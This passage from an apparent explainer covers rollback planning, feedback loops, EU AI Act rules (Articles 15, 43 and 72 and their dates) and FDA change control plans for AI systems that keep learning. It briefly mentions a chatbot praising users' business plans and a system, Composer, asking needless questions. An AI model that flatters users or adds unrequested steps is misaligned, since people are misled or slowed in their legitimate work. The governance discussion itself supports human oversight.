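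This protection means the other 99% of users must wait for the update's improvements. In the example, finding and dealing with the fault takes 12 days. That delay is usually acceptable for a change in a chatbot's tone, but for an update that closes a security hole, waiting may be riskier than releasing it quickly.

### Preparing a rollback

Rollback means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one. The company needs a saved copy of everything that determines the system's behaviour, including the weights, the instructions, the filters, the list of permitted actions, and the documents the system searches.

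*What Article 15 actually asks for*, a newsletter article from EU AI Regulation Decoded, recommends writing down what will replace the system if it fails. The replacement could be an earlier model, a simple set of rules, a human reviewer, or a refusal of the request. The document should also name the people to notify and state how accurate the replacement is expected to be. The article warns that "a fallback never exercised in a test is not a fail-safe". An old version may no longer work with the current software around it, so staff should occasionally restore one on a test server and record how long it takes.

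The company also has to decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. People who have just spent months on a new version have reasons to explain away the first bad reports. For the library's chatbot, the agreement might look like this:

| Trigger | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One reply reveals another reader's loans | Switch the chatbot off and show the catalogue search | Any librarian on duty |
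| Five wrong due dates in a day | Restore the previous version | Head of digital services, or a named deputy |
| Failed renewals above 5% for a week | Stop further updates and investigate | Head of digital services |

For more serious faults, the library requires less evidence and lets more people act. Naming one person for each decision avoids delays over who is responsible, and a deputy covers nights and holidays. The person deciding shouldn't need permission from whoever wanted the launch.

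Developers may be able to act faster than a full rollback allows, as OpenAI did by first changing GPT-4o's system prompt. Switching a product off completely, as Microsoft did with Tay, is faster still, but it leaves people who depend on the product without it.

Staff should pause automatic retraining at the same time, or the next update will be trained on conversations with the faulty version. They also need to keep that version and its logs so they can reproduce the fault to find its cause and check a repair.

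### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring the old weights does not remove the faulty version's output from the model's inputs. If the faulty version saved entries to a user's stored memory, the restored version will read them. Suppose the faulty version reached 30,000 people and saved one memory for one in ten of them. The company then has 3,000 entries to check. It can find them easily if every entry records which version wrote it. Otherwise, it must either search everyone's memory or leave the entries in place. A similar problem occurs when a user continues a conversation that began with the faulty version, because that version's replies return to the model as input.

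Ratings of the faulty version's replies also stay in the training data until someone removes them, and may bring the fault back months later. The company can remove them only if its records show which version each rating was for.

People's habits are harder to correct. Someone who started bringing business plans to a chatbot because it praised them will probably keep doing so for at least a while after the rollback. In terms of performative prediction, the company has restored the old model θ, but the data still partly reflect how people responded to the new one. The same model may therefore perform worse than it did before the update. Other users may have lost trust in the product and stopped checking whether it has improved.

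Some effects happen outside the system. A rollback does not retrieve an email that an agent sent, repair code that a programmer has already built on, or delete a screenshot. This is a reason to put the strictest limits on actions that nobody can reverse, and to accept looser limits on actions that can be corrected later.

### EU rules for systems that keep learning

For some products, companies cannot choose freely how to limit learning, because the European Union's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and safety-related AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant falls outside these rules unless someone adapts it for a high-risk purpose.

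According to the official text of Article 15(4) in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The Article sets no threshold or method. EU AI Regulation Decoded mentions a recruitment tool that learns outcomes only for the candidates it advanced, just as a bank never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The tool's provider could show that it advances a few low-scoring candidates at random and uses the results to correct its data, but regulators have yet to decide what is enough.

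Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, must be assessed again after a "substantial modification" (European Commission, *Article 43*). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, explains the exception for systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, had it covered by the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

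For example, the provider of a recruitment tool could declare that it will retrain the model every year on the last twelve months of applications, keep accuracy above 85%, and keep the difference in accuracy between men and women below 3 percentage points. An update that stays within those limits needs no new assessment. If the difference rises to 5 points, the update is outside the plan.

CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition allows more updates later, but if it covers almost anything the model might learn, it limits very little. This matters all the more because, for most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems. CERRE wants official guidance with examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. (Apple,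 Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series to which the paper belongs, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own.)

CERRE also describes how a permitted update to one system can cause problems in another. In its hypothetical hospital, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another company's system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first company recalibrates its model under a declared plan, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's thresholds were set for the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has had a substantial modification, and it is unclear who is responsible for the combination.

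Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, must examine how it interacts with other AI systems.

### When the EU rules apply

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the dates are:

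| Provision | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4), feedback loops | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 43(4), changes determined in advance | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 15 but not Articles 43 and 72, so the general date applies to those two articles. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* likewise treats Article 72 as applicable since August to the providers of many Annex I products.

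It is unclear what this requires of anyone today, because Article 6, which defines a high-risk system, has been postponed, along with the requirements that assessments and monitoring are supposed to check. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. A cautious provider would start keeping the records now, since it will need them to show how its system has changed.

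The Act will also exempt systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when an update would make it safer. For systems that learn, much will depend on whether retraining alone counts as a significant change in design.

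### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar arrangement for medical software. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which sets out changes it intends to make later. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

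- A description of the planned modifications, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner.
- A protocol for making them, including the data, the tests, the results an update must achieve, and how the manufacturer will release it.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the described changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If an update fails the tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

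An early example is Caption Guidance, software that tells medical staff without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and noted in its 2021 action plan for AI software that the manufacturer, Caption Health, had used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

The FDA reviews the plan before sale, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to write limits that permit nearly everything. But a manufacturer can describe only the changes it expects. A plan suits a model that retrains on more data of a known kind. It would be much harder to write one for a system like Composer, which asked needless questions that nobody had planned.

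### Whether tight limits remove the benefit of learning

A company that applied every limit strictly would learn very little from its users. With λ at 0.5, the model in the earlier example kept giving the old prime minister's name. Bing's users could no longer have long conversations, which many of them valued. Retraining a system every five hours brings little benefit if each version is then limited to 1% of users for 12 days. Delay can also do harm if the current version has a fault that the update would fix.

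The drawbacks of a limit are easier to see than its benefits. Within days of capping chat length, Microsoft heard from users who wanted longer chats, but nobody could report a disturbing reply that the cap had prevented. A company that relaxes its limits in response to complaints will therefore tend to relax them too far, though never relaxing them would ignore real losses. By giving a looser limit to a randomly chosen group of users, the company can measure both what people gain from it and how many more faults occur.

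One limit can also partly replace another. Cursor's Tab model can learn several times a day with little danger because a programmer has to approve each edit. If Tab could change files without approval, Cursor would need slower releases or stricter tests to keep the risk the same.

When a system's actions are hard to restrict, its developers can limit its updates instead. A model that advises doctors on doses must be able to recommend high ones, because some patients need them, and a mistake may take weeks to show. Its developers can let it propose updates based on what happened to earlier patients, but they have good reason to test those updates on old cases and release them rarely, starting with a single hospital. The model will learn more slowly than Tab, and doctors will have time to notice when an update is wrong.
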